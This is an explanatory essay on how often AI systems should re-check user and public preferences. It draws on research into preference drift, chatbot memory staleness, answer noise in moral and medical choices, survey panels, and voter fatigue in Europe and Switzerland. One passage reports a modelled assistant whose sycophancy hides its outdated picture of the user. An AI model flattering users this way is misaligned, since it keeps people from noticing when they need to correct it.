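# How often should an AI system re-consult the people whose preferences it serves?

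## What does it mean for an AI system to consult people again?

An AI system that acts for people relies on information about what they want. That information may come from a few lines a user typed months ago, or from thousands of strangers who compared sample answers before the system's release. In both cases, people keep changing after the information is collected. Consulting them again means asking what they want now, so that the system's information can be updated. Asking too rarely or too often can do harm.

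*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman named Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

The assistant could be wrong to refuse the burger or wrong to order it, and Alice's message reads the same in both cases. If she has recovered and simply wants a burger, an assistant that refuses holds her to a view she no longer has. If it is eleven at night after a bad day and she will be sorry by morning, an assistant that orders the burger drops her considered view for a passing one, which is what her instruction was meant to prevent.

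Suppose Alice is on a diet and has asked an AI system to refuse when she craves food. If it asks "do you still want me to refuse?" while she is hungry, her answer will probably reflect her hunger. She might answer differently the next morning, so the timing of the question matters as well as the frequency. Both the craving and the diet reflect Alice's own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes people's preferences as layered over different time horizons, and says a snapshot can misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

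More data doesn't always show whether a system should follow a change in people's judgments or ignore it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some people who made moral judgments over several sessions came to use fewer of the facts in front of them. A system should ignore this change if they had stopped deliberating, but follow it if their later judgments were the well-formed ones.

### Some terms

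The *preference model* is the system's stored or learned picture of what a person or a public wants. A *consultation* is a question, put to those people, whose answer can change the preference model. An agent that asks "shall I delete these files?" is consulting the user, because a "no" changes the system's picture of what the user wants from the job. A request for a star rating is not a consultation if nobody feeds the rating back into the system.

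The *consultation interval* is the time between one consultation and the next on the same matter. The matter has to be the same because an assistant may ask its owner ten questions a day without ever asking about fast food again.

*Preference drift* is gradual change in what people want, whatever its cause. *Staleness* is the gap that opens between the preference model and what people now want. It depends on both how people's preferences change and how the system updates. A sudden event can make the model stale without drift by changing what people want all at once.

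*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an assistant's estimate of its user's values moves, at every step, a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's current values. If those values keep changing at a steady rate, the estimate never catches up. With the default fraction of one tenth, it settles ten steps' worth of change behind. This lag occurs even though the modelled assistant reads its user's values perfectly at every step, which no real assistant does.

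### Asking, inferring, and leaving people free to correct

A preference model can stay current when someone asks the user, the system infers changes from what the user says and does, or the user steps in to correct the model. These methods are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

An AI system can ask the user directly, but this takes the user's attention, and the quality of the answer depends on when the system asks. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends a prompt at the time, then a lighter one after the consequences have become visible. Alice would get one question with the order and another the next day.

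Inferring takes no effort from the user, and current chatbots do a great deal of it without asking. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps short notes about its users, called memories, and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes, donated by users who had obtained their data under European privacy law. Only 84 of the notes, about 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. The researchers detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some indirect ones. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share in a larger set, where direct commands prompted 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

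Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had told the system. But a note that accurately records what someone said in March may be wrong by October. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for advice about a leg they broke playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but any plan for the user's commute ought to change.

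Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and tested each in three ways: by asking the system outright whether the old belief still held, by asking a question that took the old belief for granted, and by making an ordinary request whose proper answer depended on the change. The best off-the-shelf model in their test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The test was run in spring 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so scores have probably risen. Where both messages concerned the same fact about the user, Gemini was right 92% of the time when asked directly whether the old belief still held. When the question assumed that it did, Gemini mostly went along with it and was right only 30% of the time.

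Separate memory software did not fix this. LightMem, the best of the existing memory tools in the test, often retrieved the relevant old note when new evidence came in, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update, so outdated notes remained alongside the new evidence. The researchers' own prototype can mark a belief as unresolved instead of choosing one version, and that seems to me an obvious point at which to ask the user.

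Even with better memory, an AI system would also have trouble inferring what Alice wants from what she does. If she orders fries three times in a week, she may have changed her mind, or she may be failing at a goal she still has, and the record of orders is the same either way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which behaviour alone cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that a person systematically acts against their own preferences. The system therefore needs some assumption about how people make mistakes, and it can't get that assumption from behaviour alone.

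That leaves the standing right to correct or stop the system at any time. ChatGPT's users have a version of it, since they can review, edit and delete what ChatGPT remembers about them. People need this right because they may have to stop the system before the next scheduled consultation. Someone still has to ask them about their preferences, though, because people who are unhappy with the preference model may not change it themselves.

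But people have to notice what a system remembers about them before they can correct it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about how chatbots remember. Some believed that memory lasted only as long as a single chat window, and one was unsure whether the feature existed. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common such beliefs are, but they show how someone who would have wanted to use a right to correct can fail to use it.

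Bad results alert people to only some errors, so a defender of the correction right can't rely on them to prompt every correction. A user with a broken leg who receives a cycling route will complain at once. But a user has nothing to react to when the assistant never suggests a restaurant because of a note from two years ago.

Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, can make the problem even harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues first assume that people use an assistant less as its picture of them goes out of date, but then point out that this presumes people can detect the staleness, which is "far from obvious". When they add sycophancy to the model, use stays high while the gap remains. They argue that human control requires both the ability to override a system and the ability to tell when an override is necessary. The standing right gives people only the ability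 to override, but a well-timed question can help them notice when they need to.

### Three scales

Consultation looks different depending on whether it concerns one task, one person over years, or a whole public.

An agent booking a trip might find halfway through that the cheap fare is non-refundable, and stop for approval before paying. Only minutes have passed since it last consulted the traveller, so her values have hardly had time to drift. But the situation has changed, and she had no view about refunds until they came up. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that preferences emerge through interaction, and that methods which rely on a fixed representation of preferences miss this. An approval prompt may therefore help to form a preference as well as check one.

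The cyclist's assistant works over years. Jobs, health and tastes change in that time, and the assistant learns of most changes indirectly or never. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) adds that people also withdraw information over long use. This is a separate demand, because a user may want the assistant to drop a belief without replacing it.

An AI system can also serve a whole public, as when millions of people use a model governed by one set of rules. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out such rules for Claude models. Among other things, it covers how Claude should weigh Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model and the end users against one another, and it leaves room for further guidelines on matters such as medical advice. No single user can edit these rules, so a user who disagrees can only complain or leave, and consultation has to be collective. *AI Finds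 A Way* (2026) suggests that as attitudes and laws change, alignment may require periodically asking the affected populations for their preferences, for instance by voting.

In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says the constitution is "likely to change in important ways in the future" because the company's own understanding will improve. A change in what the public wants would be a different reason to revise it, and could happen at a different time.

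### Static and dynamic alignment

"Do what people want" can mean what they wanted at the time of the instruction or what they want now. Suppose a customer asks a café on Monday for the soup of the day all week, and Monday's soup is tomato. The waiter could take this to mean tomato soup every day or whatever soup is on the board each day. Static alignment ties an AI system to what people wanted at training time. Dynamic alignment ties it to what they want now, so its aims change when theirs do.

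Standard preference training assumes the static version. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output people will favour. They then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the system directly on the comparisons. As Tomašev and colleagues observe, both methods fix the signal when the data is collected, and neither updates it after release.

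Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat preferences as fixed when a system deals with people over fairly short timescales and apart from their wider social setting. This simplification breaks down over longer timescales, because people learn, reflect, adapt to what is available to them, and sometimes set out to acquire a new taste. Some of these changes leave a person better informed, which is a reason to follow the newer preference. Without that improvement, newness alone is little reason to give a preference more weight.

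A chatbot with memory mixes the two kinds of alignment. Its general behaviour depends on training data with a fixed date, but it also keeps notes that it updates as the user talks. The system can still be static in practice if it treats its latest inference about the user as settled.

Dynamic alignment is an improvement for the cyclist, but it may not be for Alice. She asked for a static assistant where food is concerned, and a dynamic one would have to work out whether her wish to be bound is still one of her preferences. Carroll and colleagues, who build a formal model of changing preferences, doubt that there is a definitive answer to which preferences a system should optimise in such cases.

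### Responsiveness against stability

Consulting people more often generally makes a system more responsive but less stable, and it takes up more of their attention. A system that updates readily keeps up with people as they change, but it also responds to their bad moods and takes a careless answer as seriously as a careful one. If the system updates slowly, people can rely on an instruction they gave when they were calmer, but it may keep applying that instruction after the reasons for it are gone.

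In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, a strong pull towards a user's past values provides consistency when society changes slowly, but holds the user back when it changes fast. Updating more quickly reduces this harm, but they warn that in practice it could make a system swing back and forth. They also acknowledge that their model treats every social change as worth adapting to. If a change is harmful, attachment to older preferences might protect people.

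If an assistant asked Alice at every meal whether her rule still held, it would protect her very little, but if it never asked, it might still be refusing her fries ten years after she recovered.

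## How fast do preferences change, and how much of the change is noise?

How often Alice's assistant should ask about her preferences depends partly on how fast they change. This is hard to measure because of *response instability*, which means giving different answers to the same question at different times. Some of this instability is real change, but some is noise, because people's answers often differ even when their preferences haven't changed. A system that treats noise as change will keep rewriting a preference model that was right.

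### The same question, days apart

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how many years of life a transplant would add and how long they had been waiting. Each session contained 60 pairs, and people completed up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

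The larger of the two experiments included 52 people in its analysis. They departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three repeated pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three that divided participants. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. A pop-up window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. So people mostly stood by their choices when they made them, including those they would reverse on another day.

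*Moral Change or Noise?* reports a larger version of the experiment, by much the same team. The analysis uses the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 comparisons, including six repeated pairs that now appeared twice. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and no participant's sessions spanned more than about two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

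The researchers used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each detail, and so how close the two patients in a repeated pair seemed to them. Answers were less stable when the patients seemed closer. The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, since it tracks how people deliberate. That goes a little far, because pure noise would also produce more flips on close pairs, where a very slight random influence can change the answer. Still, a system can use the link between closeness and instability to predict where answers will be unreliable.

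To test whether people's overall way of deciding had changed, the researchers fitted a separate statistical rule to each session's answers and compared the rules' predictions. Agreement fell only weakly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Rules fitted to so few answers can also differ when the person hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who applied one fixed policy without error, and rules fitted to different sessions still gave the same prediction on only about 89% of comparisons, against about 80% for real people. More than half of the disagreement in the real data could therefore have arisen without anyone changing.

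The larger study then divided its participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted rule across sessions | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple rules and leaned more and more on the detail they cared about most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, from a more complex start |
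| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many details, with little change in how they used them |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most details and shifted the weight among them from session to session |

A split at the median puts about half the sample on the unstable side however steady people are, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. But the groups do differ in how well an AI model would work for them. When the researchers trained small neural networks on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. The gap was 5 points when they trained GPT-2, a language model, on everyone's pooled choices, though it did worse than the small networks for every group.

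Part of that gap is noise in people's answers. If someone gives their less usual answer one time in five, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong one time in five. The growth in errors over time is better evidence of staleness. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it predicted, in three tests out of four. The increase was smaller for everyone else.

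The participants were laypeople deciding about invented patients, and a transplant doctor might answer more consistently. The two experiments also spanned only days, which is a short time for values to change. Most of what they measured is probably ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, which any estimate of real change has to account for.

### Treatment choices over months

Medical records of the care that seriously ill patients say they would want near the end of life are a close counterpart to the preference model, since doctors may consult them months later. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

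Studies that assessed patients' preferences more times found more change. Among the 15 better-quality studies, each additional assessment was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose preferences changed. Neither the length of follow-up nor the time between assessments made a clear difference. Murali and colleagues take this to mean that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent assessments miss much of the change. They add that earlier reviews, which found preferences stable, drew on studies that assessed them only twice, a short time apart.

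Random error could also explain this pattern. The review counts a patient as unstable after a single change, so asking more times gives errors more chances to make a stable patient look unstable. Suppose no patient ever changes their mind, but each answer to a yes-or-no question has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Asking twice would make 18% of patients look unstable, and asking seven times, the most in any of the reviewed studies, would raise that to 52%.

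Random error can't explain all of the change, though. In one study, recently hospitalised patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to move towards quality of life over length of life. In several studies, patients who misunderstood their prognosis also changed more. But some of these causes are temporary. Murali and colleagues mention an older study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotional state.

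Some preferences are also steadier than others in the same person. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked them to rate the importance of six aims. Only 33 of 54 gave a stable rating to extending life, while at least 80% were stable on each of the other five aims, which included comfort and independence. A single consultation interval would be too long for some preferences or too short for others.

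Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, and relying less on what a document recorded earlier. An AI system could similarly ask about a preference when a decision is about to depend on it, provided the person is able to answer then.

### Attitudes over years

Researchers need at least three answers from the same person to check whether the person keeps a new answer or goes back to the old one. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how answers vary. Under active updating, a person's answer is their last answer plus whatever has influenced them since, so changes carry forward. Under settled dispositions, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary influence, so changes fade.

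The accounts differ in how they predict a third answer. If people update, the second answer is the best guide and the first adds nothing to it. If people have baselines, both earlier answers are equally informative. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated:

answer 3 = α + β × [φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight on the more recent of the two. A φ of 0.5 is consistent with a stable baseline, and a φ near 1 is consistent with lasting change.

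They applied this to 183 measures from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For about 40% of the measures, they found no evidence of lasting change.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes were temporary, about half of these people, or 129, should give the new answer again at the third interview, because the answer that differed from their usual view was as likely to be the first as the second. The actual number was 147, and the extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample. The share of people who changed lastingly was also below 1% on most measures, and it was never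 above 5%.

Lasting changes tend to have visible causes. Changes in views on gay rights lasted more than most, and they came in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Confidence in the executive branch showed lasting change in the panel during which the presidency changed hands. Changes in habits with outside support, such as going to church, also tended to last. On some topics, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

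Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a second method on the same measures to compare the settled dispositions and active updating accounts in 536 sets of three interviews. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the sets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Vaisey and Kiley advise assuming that a change in someone's survey answer won't be permanent.

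But four years may be too short to catch slow change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six longer-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures, and found that people do change persistently over their lives. These lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated substantially from year to year.

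Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, points out that both sides expect lasting change in adulthood to be small, so its size can't settle which of them is right. He instead tested whether particular events change political orientations. Across panels from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, he found no substantive effect from marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment or retirement. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, examined 610 survey items and found that change within people is common but accounts for little of the systematic variation in answers.

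The two sides disagree mainly about why adults change and how much it matters. Both accept that lasting change is slow and that much of the change between interviews is temporary.

An AI system shouldn't use these rates directly. The sociologists compare change within a person to the differences between people, because they want to explain how people differ. An assistant has one user, and a change that is small compared with those differences can still make its model of the user's preferences wrong. The surveys also mostly cover matters such as politics, religion and gender roles, whereas a preference for cycling to work depends on the person's job, route and health, and can end within a day.

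The method also misses any shift that everyone makes in the same direction and by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it and φ doesn't change. Kiley and Vaisey's low figures therefore can't show that a public's views as a whole have stayed the same.

Stable opinions don't necessarily reflect a person's values either. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, studied two panels with more than 22,000 people and found no compelling evidence that stable opinions are substantially more principled, though political scientists have long assumed that they rest on values. Getting the same answer from someone five times helps a system predict their next answer, but it doesn't show how much they care.

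### Why choices don't show what kind of change has occurred

Suppose a man who always had his assistant book flights has asked for the train three times in a row. Any of the kinds of change that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish could explain his requests.

- *Learning:* he has found out that the train is just as quick from door to door.
- *Reflection:* he already cared about emissions, and has thought through what that means for his travel.
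- *Adaptation:* his local airport dropped the route, and he has come to feel that he never much liked flying.
- *Drift:* his taste has moved for no reason he could name. (*Preference drift* is the broader term.)
- *Volition:* he has decided to become someone who travels slowly, and is practising.

As with Alice's fries, the record is the same in every case, but the assistant should respond differently to each. If he learned something about journey times, he would probably want to know when a faster flight appears. If he adapted to losing the route, he might want to hear that it has reopened, and the fact that he is content now is weak evidence that he wouldn't. If he is trying to change his own habits, a reminder about cheap flights works against him.

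Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a partial remedy of aiming for what a person would want if they knew more or had thought harder. That handles changes that come from learning and reflection but doesn't settle the other cases.

The kidney experiments had the same difficulty. People who considered many details and kept changing their answers may not have formed a preference yet, in which case a system should wait and keep asking. Or they may want to weigh each case afresh because the stakes are so high. *Moral Change or Noise?* suggests that a system could then follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies. Even with hundreds of choices from some participants, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation applied to which people, and they conclude that systems need people's reasons as well as their choices.

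Asking people why their ratings changed can reveal reasons that the ratings alone don't show. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people rated chatbot conversations and then rated 71 of them again, about 44 hours later on average. Their trust ratings changed 40 times, and 32 of those changes were downward. In interviews, participants explained some of the changes. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading further and having "more time to sit with it". A study of eight volunteers can't establish how often such things happen.

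A system can ask, "You've taken the train three times now. Do you prefer it, or was there a problem with the flights?" The reply won't be fully reliable, since the kidney researchers also found differences between how people said they decided and what their choices implied. The question may also change what the person wants, and so may the system's own conduct. Even so, an imperfect answer can help distinguish a preference for the train from a problem with the flights, which many more bookings would not do.

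### When to confirm before updating

Suppose an assistant has correctly recorded a yes-or-no preference for each of 1,000 users and asks them all again. Since the last consultation, 2% of the users have changed their preference, and 5% of the new answers are mistaken, meaning the opposite of what the user wants. Of the 20 users who have changed, 19 say so. Of the 980 who haven't, 49 mistakenly give the opposite of their earlier answer. The assistant receives 68 answers that differ from its records, and only 19 of them, or 28%, reflect real change.

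If the system asks those 68 people again, about 18 of the 19 who changed will repeat their new answer, while only two or three of the other 49 will repeat their mistake. Two contrary answers in a row therefore reflect a real change about 88% of the time.

In general, if a share *c* of people change and a share *e* of answers are mistaken, the probability of real change after *n* contrary answers in a row is:

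c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)eⁿ]

The error rate matters a lot. The table holds real change at 2% and varies the share of mistaken answers over roughly the range found in the kidney experiments, from easy pairs to hard ones.

| Mistaken answers | After one contrary answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 15% | 10% | 40% | 79% |

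All of this assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make a second more likely. Real errors often share a cause, such as a bad mood or a confusing question. If half of the people who answer mistakenly would repeat the mistake, two contrary answers reflect real change only about 43% of the time, instead of 88%. For this reason, an immediate "are you sure?" is an especially weak check. In the kidney experiment that used one, people almost never changed their answer when asked, yet many of them chose differently in another session. A confirmation is more reliable if the question is asked on a different day and in different words.

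The 28% also assumes that the stored preference was right. If it rests on a single earlier answer with the same 5% error rate, and the assistant has no other evidence, the new answer is what the user now wants about 58% of the time. When it is, the usual reason is that the first answer was wrong. Asking a second question helps here too, whichever answer was wrong. Deciding how much weight the older answers should keep takes a separate calculation.

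If a user has just left hospital or changed jobs, the chance that a related preference has changed may be far higher than 2%. If that chance is 30% and the error rate is still 5%, a single contrary answer reflects a real change 89% of the time, so confirming it adds little.

A system should therefore confirm a contrary answer before updating when no event explains it and the user finds the question close, and when the update would affect many later decisions or be hard to undo. It can usually update at once when something in the user's life has made a change likely, or when the user explains what has changed. In the example, confirming requires a second question for only 68 of the 1,000 users. Updating on the first answer would make a correct preference model wrong for 49 users. Waiting for a second answer cuts that to two or three, but misses about one more user whose preference really had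 changed.

An assistant can carry out a request before deciding whether to update its preference model. For example, it can book today's train and keep the stored preference for flights until it knows more. If a user tells it to stop doing something, it should stop at once and work out the long-term preference later. Alice's case is harder because she asked in advance that requests like her burger order not count, so her assistant can't treat the order as harmless while it waits until morning to confirm.

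## Do people stop voting when they are asked to vote often?

Asking people a second time helps separate real change from error, but only if they still answer. *Fatigue* means that frequent asking has made people less willing to answer, or less careful when they do. Votes are a good place to look for fatigue because governments ask the same people repeatedly and count how many respond.

### The duty to vote

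A standard account in political science treats voting as a balance of costs and benefits. A person votes if this total is above zero:

P × B − C + D

B is what the voter gains if their side wins, and P is the chance that their one vote decides the result. C is the burden of voting, such as the time it takes to read about the issues and get to a polling station. D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty. In a large electorate P is almost zero, so P × B is too, even for someone who cares a lot about the result. Whether people vote therefore depends mostly on whether D is larger than C.

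Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, argues that people think a good citizen votes as long as the effort is reasonable. Voting every time takes far more effort in a year with four elections than in a year with one. When that effort adds up, people still believe in the duty to vote but feel excused from it for a while. Some then skip an election even though voting in it takes no more effort than voting in the last one.

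To test this, Kostelka surveyed 12,221 people in Czechia, France, Poland, Romania and Slovakia in late 2023. Each read about Peter, a regular voter who felt busy at work and didn't vote in the year's legislative election. In one version, that was the year's only election. In three others, Peter had already voted that year in either a presidential, a municipal or a European election. In the last, he had voted in all three. Respondents rated his decision from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable).

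The average rating was 4.48 with no earlier election, 4.63 after one and 4.89 after three. The kind of election held earlier made no clear difference. People who saw voting as a duty and people interested in politics judged Peter more harshly overall. The number of elections affected both groups as much as everyone else, although Kostelka had expected it to affect them less.

The effect is small. Whether Peter's year included an earlier election accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. Kostelka thinks the real effect could be larger, because people tend to excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others. But Peter had also voted more often in the versions with more elections, so respondents may have been giving him credit for turning out three times rather than thinking that four elections are a lot to ask. The ratings also measure opinions of Peter, not respondents' own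 decisions about whether to vote.

### How far turnout falls

Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023) studied turnout in elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019 in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*. They found that frequent votes reduce turnout even in the most important elections and make parties less effective at getting people to the polls.

The main measure in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* is an index that adds up earlier votes, giving more weight to recent ones. Each earlier vote counts for 100 / (100 + days since it took place), so a vote 100 days ago counts for 0.5 and a vote a year ago for about 0.2. In legislative elections, where turnout averaged 75%, each additional point on the index is associated with turnout about 2.9 percentage points lower. A vote 100 days earlier therefore corresponds to a drop of about 1.4 points, and a vote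 a year earlier to a drop of about 0.6 points. The busiest schedule in the data scored 3.26, which corresponds to a drop of about 9 points.

The researchers also grouped earlier votes by how long ago they were held. Turnout was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each vote in the previous five weeks, 0.7 points lower for each vote between six months and two years before, and no lower for votes four to five years before. So fatigue from a vote seems to fade, mostly within months.

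Comparisons like these can mislead, because a political crisis might both cause extra elections and put people off voting. Britain's general election of June 2017 is a cleaner test. Some English constituencies had held local elections about five weeks earlier and others hadn't. Turnout was normally about 3 percentage points higher in the first group, but in 2017 the gap was less than 2 points. Kostelka and colleagues estimate that the local elections lowered general election turnout by between 0.4 and 1.3 points, depending on what else they took into account.

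The German state of Hesse provides another test, because its towns and districts elect their mayors and district heads at different times. When the whole state votes on the same day, some places have recently held a local election and others haven't. Garmann (2017), in *Election frequency, choice fatigue, and voter turnout*, found that turnout drops significantly at the later of two elections held close together, and drops more when people consider that election less important.

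Garmann found no effect in federal elections, the most important ones, but his method assumed that each extra day between two elections mattered equally. *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*, by Kostelka and colleagues, uses the same data but tests whether turnout was lower when there had been a local election in the previous 100 days. It finds a loss of 0.4 points, or up to 0.9 points when the 2013 election is added. Their other results gave them a reason to look at the first few months. But they chose the new measure after seeing that the old one showed no effect, and only 6% of their cases fell within the 100 days, so the British result is stronger evidence.

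Holding one extra vote lowers turnout in a national election by between half a percentage point and two and a half points, so very few people stop voting because of it. None of these studies looks separately at repeat referendums on a question that voters have already rejected, where people may feel pressured as well as tired.

### Switzerland

Swiss voters decide about nine national questions a year, over about three voting days, and their cantons (similar to states) add more. Turnout is low. According to Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland* (2026), 46.7% of eligible voters took part in the 2023 federal election. In June 2026, 58.9% voted on an initiative to limit immigration, which is high for a referendum.

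Turnout has stopped falling, though. In federal elections it reached its lowest point, 42.2%, in 1995, and it has stayed above 45% since 2003. Frequent voting also isn't the only reason turnout is low. Andreas Goldberg, a political scientist Swissinfo interviewed, points out that Swiss elections rarely change who governs, so people have less reason to vote in them.

A turnout of 45% could mean that more than half of the public has given up on voting, or that nearly everyone votes some of the time. Goldberg and his colleagues checked which was true in the canton of Geneva, using official records that identify each voter by an anonymous code. Over 30 voting days, about 10% of people voted every time, about 10% never voted, and the rest voted some of the time.

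Nenad Stojanović, another political scientist, gave SwissCommunity a different split: a quarter of Swiss people always vote, a fifth never do, and 55% decide case by case. Geneva's figures come from a register and don't rely on people's memories of how often they voted, which tend to be too high. But any such split depends on how many votes the researchers count. Over 30 voting days, a person who misses just one because of illness counts as an occasional voter.

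Occasional voters decide whether to vote based partly on the question. In 1992, 79% of eligible Swiss voters voted on joining the European Economic Area, but only about a quarter voted on a law about animal diseases in 2012. Goldberg and Pascal Sciarini found that people are more likely to vote when they consider a question important and less likely when it is complex. Fatigue may explain some of the low turnout, but some people don't vote because they have no strong view and leave the question to others.

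### Do the missing voters change the result?

Until 1999, surveys after each national vote in Switzerland asked non-voters how they would have voted. *How representative are referendums?* (Leininger and Heyne, 2017) used the answers to estimate what the whole public wanted in 148 referendums between 1981 and 1999. About 11 of the results, or 7.4%, went against the estimated majority view.

They then compared the results with parliament's decisions. In about 27 cases, the referendum overturned parliament's decision and gave most people what they wanted. In about four, it overturned a decision that most people supported. So even with average turnout near 41%, referendums moved policy toward public opinion more often than away from it.

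When turnout was 8 points higher, the gap between the vote and public opinion was only about one point smaller, and Leininger and Heyne found no significant link between turnout and results that went against majority opinion. One reason is that only nine of the 148 votes came within two points of 50%, so in most cases the missing voters would have needed very different views from those who voted to change the result.

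These figures may be too reassuring. The estimates leave out almost a quarter of the people surveyed, who had no opinion on the question. The non-voters who did answer might have chosen differently if they had followed the campaign. Some people also claim to have backed the winning side when they didn't, which makes the result look more representative than it was. Leininger and Heyne expect their method to understate the problem, and they mention a study of the canton of Vaud that found a much larger effect. When Vaud made voting compulsory in 1925, almost everyone voted, and support for left-wing positions rose by 20 percentage points.

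Léonie C. Marti, a legal scholar also quoted by Swissinfo, objects that the same social groups are always missing. Goldberg agrees that this would be a problem but is less worried because most people still vote occasionally. The Geneva figures can't settle the disagreement, because a student who votes on ten of 30 days and a pensioner who votes on 25 both count as occasional voters, even though the pensioner has cast two and a half times as many ballots. In the 2015 federal election, according to SwissCommunity, 30% of people aged 18 to 24 voted, compared with 67% of those aged 65 to 74.

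### More questions or more voting days

If frequent voting wears people out, Swiss voters should know less and care less when they have more to decide. *Overstrained Citizens?* (Stutzer, Baltensperger and Meier, 2019) tests this with data on more than 3,500 national and cantonal questions. The government tends to put the most important national questions to a vote on their own, which makes it hard to tell whether voters are reacting to the number of questions or to their content. The study therefore relies mainly on cantonal questions, which cantons appear to schedule without regard to the national ballot.

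When a canton added five or more questions of its own, people were about 2 percentage points less likely to know what a national question was about. But turnout was 1.9 points higher, and voters were no more likely to reject change or to follow parties at either end of the political spectrum. People didn't seem to know less after a busy year, and if anything knew slightly more after one with many national questions.

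Stutzer and colleagues also followed the same people over several years. In periods with more national questions, people were more satisfied with democracy and felt they had more political influence. The researchers conclude that the Swiss were not generally overstrained, but warn that even more questions could overstrain them.

This seems to contradict the findings on turnout in the rest of Europe, but the studies measure different things. Kostelka and colleagues count separate votes, while the extra cantonal questions arrive on the same day and in the same envelope as the national ones. Suppose casting a ballot takes a fixed effort F, however many questions it contains, and making up one's mind takes an effort I for each question. The total effort for n questions is:

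- on one day: F + nI
- on n separate days: nF + nI

Asking the questions together saves (n − 1) × F, but people still have to think about each one. It should therefore raise turnout without making people better informed, which is roughly what Stutzer and colleagues found.

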